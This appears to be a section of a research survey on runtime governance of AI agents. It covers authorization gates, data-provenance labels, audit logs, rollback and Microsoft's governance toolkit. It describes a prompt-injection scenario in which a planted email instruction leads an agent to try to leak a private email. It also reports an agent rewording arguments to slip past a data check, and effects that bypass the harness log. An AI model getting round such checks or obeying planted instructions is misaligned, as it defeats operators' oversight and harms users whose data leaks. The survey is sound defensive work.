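Zhang and colleagues tested twelve scenarios with business tools, such as refunds and messaging, under three sets of declarations. The table counts refused calls.

| Tools the operator had declared | Refused for lack of authority | Refused because of data or file paths |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 5 | 23 |
| Only those each scenario needed | 5 | 16 |
| None | 11 | 8 |

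With broad permissions, most refusals came from the data check. The refusal counts don't show how many attacks AGATE prevented, because an agent that retries can be refused several times. The paper's 153 attack records don't show this either, because they are a collection of tested scenarios, including some that the models refused without AGATE.

In an earlier round, the data check failed on a task that involved permanently deleting emails. AGATE refused a call because its arguments matched text from a registered source. The agent rewrote the arguments, they no longer matched, and the call reached a simulated deletion tool. FIDES-style labels would have persisted through the rewriting, but they would also have blocked more legitimate work. A rule requiring a separate grant for every permanent deletion would have covered this case however the arguments were worded.

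The data check also interfered with harmless work. AGATE refused eight calls across six of the 11 file-processing scenarios without an attack. Five of the refusals came from legitimate reuse of text, two from false matches on file names, and one from a correct application of the rule. The researchers did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

Across 252 monitored runs of 63 scenarios, the replayed graph matched the live graph for every scenario on both platforms. But the logs contained only 334 of 376 expected stages on one platform and 328 of 376 on the other. A replay can match the live graph and still be incomplete, because both graphs come from the same log.

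### Records for replanning, delegation and recovery

An agent's state also changes between tool calls, for example when the harness shortens a long context or restores an earlier version of a run. Shah and Kathrotia propose a record for each of eight such transfers. Each record contains the authority for the transfer, the checks that ran, and hashes and labels for the input and output. The table applies their scheme to four situations.

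| Situation | What the harness records | What depends on the record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent replans or retries | The approval, how often it has led to an action, and the user's constraints | Limits on repeated actions, and a check that the new plan respects the constraints |
| The agent delegates | The task, the labels on its data, the permissions passed on, and the result | A rule that the subagent can't have more authority than the agent that delegated to it |
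| The harness rolls the run back | Matching versions of the files, conversation and memory, the model server's session, and actions that have already taken effect | A complete restoration |
| The agent resumes after a crash | Approval counts stored outside the conversation, and hashes of the rules and memories it loads | Protection against reused approvals and altered rules |

The agent needs to record the user's constraints separately because a summary of the conversation may leave them out. In a benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, methods for shortening the context kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If the Project X user had said "leave out the salary figures", a later plan might omit that instruction.

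The model server's session matters because the server may cache text it has already processed. In one cited study, cached text from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the harness had removed that text from the conversation.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their records on 240 simulated runs, half of them with an injected fault. The full records revealed 98.3% of the faults without a false alarm, while a log of tool calls revealed 16.7%. The full records also identified the step responsible in 98.3% of the faulty runs, compared with 48.3% when the links between inputs and outputs were removed. The researchers chose faults that their records were designed to expose, so the results support the choice of fields but don't show how well the records would work on unexpected failures.

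### Where Microsoft's toolkit sits

Microsoft (2026) offers an open-source Agent Governance Toolkit that integrates with agent frameworks such as LangGraph. Microsoft says the toolkit sits between the agent's MCP client and the servers that provide its tools, and that its functions include scanning tool descriptions before the model sees them, checking each call against written rules, inspecting the results, and keeping a hash-chained log. The toolkit was still in public preview in April 2026.

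This is a suitable place for all three checks, but the toolkit doesn't collect all the records they need. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit doesn't track which sources influenced a decision or connect individually permitted calls to each other. If the policy lets an agent read a customer database and post to Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel. The log shows what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action succeeded.

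In the Project X example, a rule about destinations could block the outsider's address. If the planted instruction named the wrong colleague instead, the toolkit would have no record of where that address came from. The company says in its announcement that inspecting results catches hostile instructions, but it says in its list of limitations that the toolkit does not detect indirect prompt injection that corrupts the agent's reasoning. An operator should therefore treat the inspection as a partial filter.

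### Rollback, compensation or neither

How late a check can come depends partly on whether someone can undo the action. Rollback restores the earlier state, while compensation offsets the effect with another action, such as a refund. *Revisable by Design* (2026) compares this distinction to sagas, a 1987 method for long database transactions whose steps have compensating actions.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must be allowed to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. The table compares three actions.

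| Action | What is possible afterwards | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a private file | Rollback from a saved copy | Save the copy; a review of the edit can wait |
| Payment | Compensation, if someone will return the money | Check the recipient, amount and approval before paying |
| Disclosure of a secret | Neither | Label the secret when the agent reads it, then check every outgoing call |

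Even a file edit becomes harder to undo with time. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole file always erased any changes a colleague had made since the agent's edit. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's work if the two were in separate paragraphs. If both had edited the same line, the software left the file unchanged, so the agent's edit was not undone. A post-hoc check is therefore more useful soon after the edit.

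Payments are hard to classify because a refund may compensate for one, but *Task-State Governance* (2026) lists completed financial settlements as irreversible. Whether compensation is possible depends on who received the money, since a reputable shop will probably return a mistaken payment and an attacker will not. The recipient is therefore one of the facts a provenance check should establish before the agent pays.

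Runtime tracking has to start before the agent proposes to disclose a secret. If the harness doesn't label a password when the agent reads it, a later check may not recognise the password in a reworded message. Replacing the password after a disclosure limits further damage, but it can't reverse anything the recipient has already done with the old one.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo what it did to other systems. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (*ACRFence*, 2026) restored an agent to a point before it made a simulated bank transfer. In all ten trials, the agent made the transfer again with a new reference number, so the bank's duplicate check did not detect the repeat. They proposed a log of irreversible effects that the harness would check after a restoration, but had not yet built it.

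The harness can also delay an action until it has checked the rest of the task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps file changes in a separate copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the whole task before releasing either. In the researchers' test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows before any harmful effect, while adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around risks that Cordon was designed to detect. Holding a message back doesn't work if the agent needs the reply to continue.

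Few systems can reverse their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that policy writers specify which actions allow compensation and require explicit authorisation for the rest.

### Project X in a combined design

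The following untested example combines AGATE's grants, FIDES-style labels and an outbox like Cordon's. The operator lets the agent read the mailbox and staff directory, but requires the user's approval for every outgoing email.

| Step | Record | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for the summary | The request and the user's identity | Start the run under the operator's declarations |
| 2. The agent looks up the manager | The call, and the address with a "trusted" label | Allow |
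| 3. The agent reads the project emails and the rest of the mailbox | The call, and each email with its sender, permitted readers and an "untrusted" label | Allow, because reading sends nothing outside |
| 4. The agent follows the planted instruction and proposes to send the private email to the outsider | The full call, its match with the outsider's email, and the rule that applies | Refuse, because the outsider may not read the private email |
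| 5. The agent proposes to send the summary to the manager | The call, the directory as the recipient's source, and the emails the model had read | Hold the message in the outbox and ask the user |
| 6. The user approves | A grant for one sending of this exact message | Compare the message with the grant, use up the grant, and send |
| 7. The mail server accepts the message | The server's receipt, linked to the grant | Refuse any further sending under this grant |
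| 8. An investigator reviews the refusal the next day | The finding, linked to the outsider's email | Block the sender and search other runs and memories for the same email |

All three checks use the record of the outsider's email. The gate uses it to recognise the outsider's address, the harness to warn the user that untrusted text may have shaped the summary, and the investigator to find other runs that read the email.

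The planted text could still have put a false statement in the summary. If the user approves the message without noticing it, the agent can only compensate by sending the manager a correction.

### What the combination costs

Researchers have measured parts of such a design, but not the whole. The figures come from different systems and can't be added together.

| Component | Measured cost | What the measurement leaves out |
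|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia's records | Median of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer, and about 524 bytes per record | Full text, screenshots and checks that need a model |
| Microsoft's toolkit | Under 0.1 milliseconds to evaluate the policy for a call; 5 to 50 milliseconds for an exchange between agents on different machines | Tracking of data sources |
| AGATE | Refusals in 6 of 11 harmless scenarios | Delay during the run, and failed tasks |
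| Cordon | Median of 4.17 milliseconds for a rollback | Compensation for effects already released |
| Waghmare and Sufi's guard | 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless recorded runs | How users would respond, and what the agent would do next |

Recording takes little storage or time. The records for a run with 1,000 transfers would take up about half a megabyte and add less than a tenth of a second, even at the slowest median. A million such runs a day would produce about half a terabyte, not counting the full text.

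Approvals take far more time. Waghmare and Sufi's guard, which requests approval based on how reversible an action is, would have made about 1.6 requests per harmless run. If the user needed 30 seconds for each, that would add about 47 seconds per run. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

Taking reversibility into account did not reduce the number of requests. A simple rule that distinguished only reads from writes would have made 1,895 requests. The guard covered all 29 attack actions the researchers could identify, while the simple rule covered 18. This difference came entirely from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data.

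### The case against a shared gate and log

A shared record can spread one mistake to every check. If the harness labels the outsider's email as trusted, the gate may allow the hijacked call, the tracker will pass on the wrong label, and the investigator will find that label in the log. Separate systems might produce conflicting results, which would reveal the error.

A shared gate can also fail for every agent at once. Microsoft's toolkit allows every call if nobody has loaded a policy, and Microsoft warns that its dashboard may still display "governed". The toolkit refuses a call if an error occurs while it is evaluating a policy. That is safer, but a persistent error could stop all work. An attacker could also flood the log with events, and Shah and Kathrotia leave open how to protect it.

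None of the three checks covers an action that bypasses the harness. In an OpenClaw test by Zhang and colleagues, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool finished, and it left no record. The gate had no new call to refuse, the tracker had no data to label, and replaying the log could not have revealed that the effect was missing from it.

Operators therefore need some controls that don't depend on the harness. The mail server can refuse outside recipients for the agent's account, and the computer can restrict the agent's network connections. The mail server should also keep its own log. A message that appears in that log but not in the agent's log reveals a gap in the boundary.
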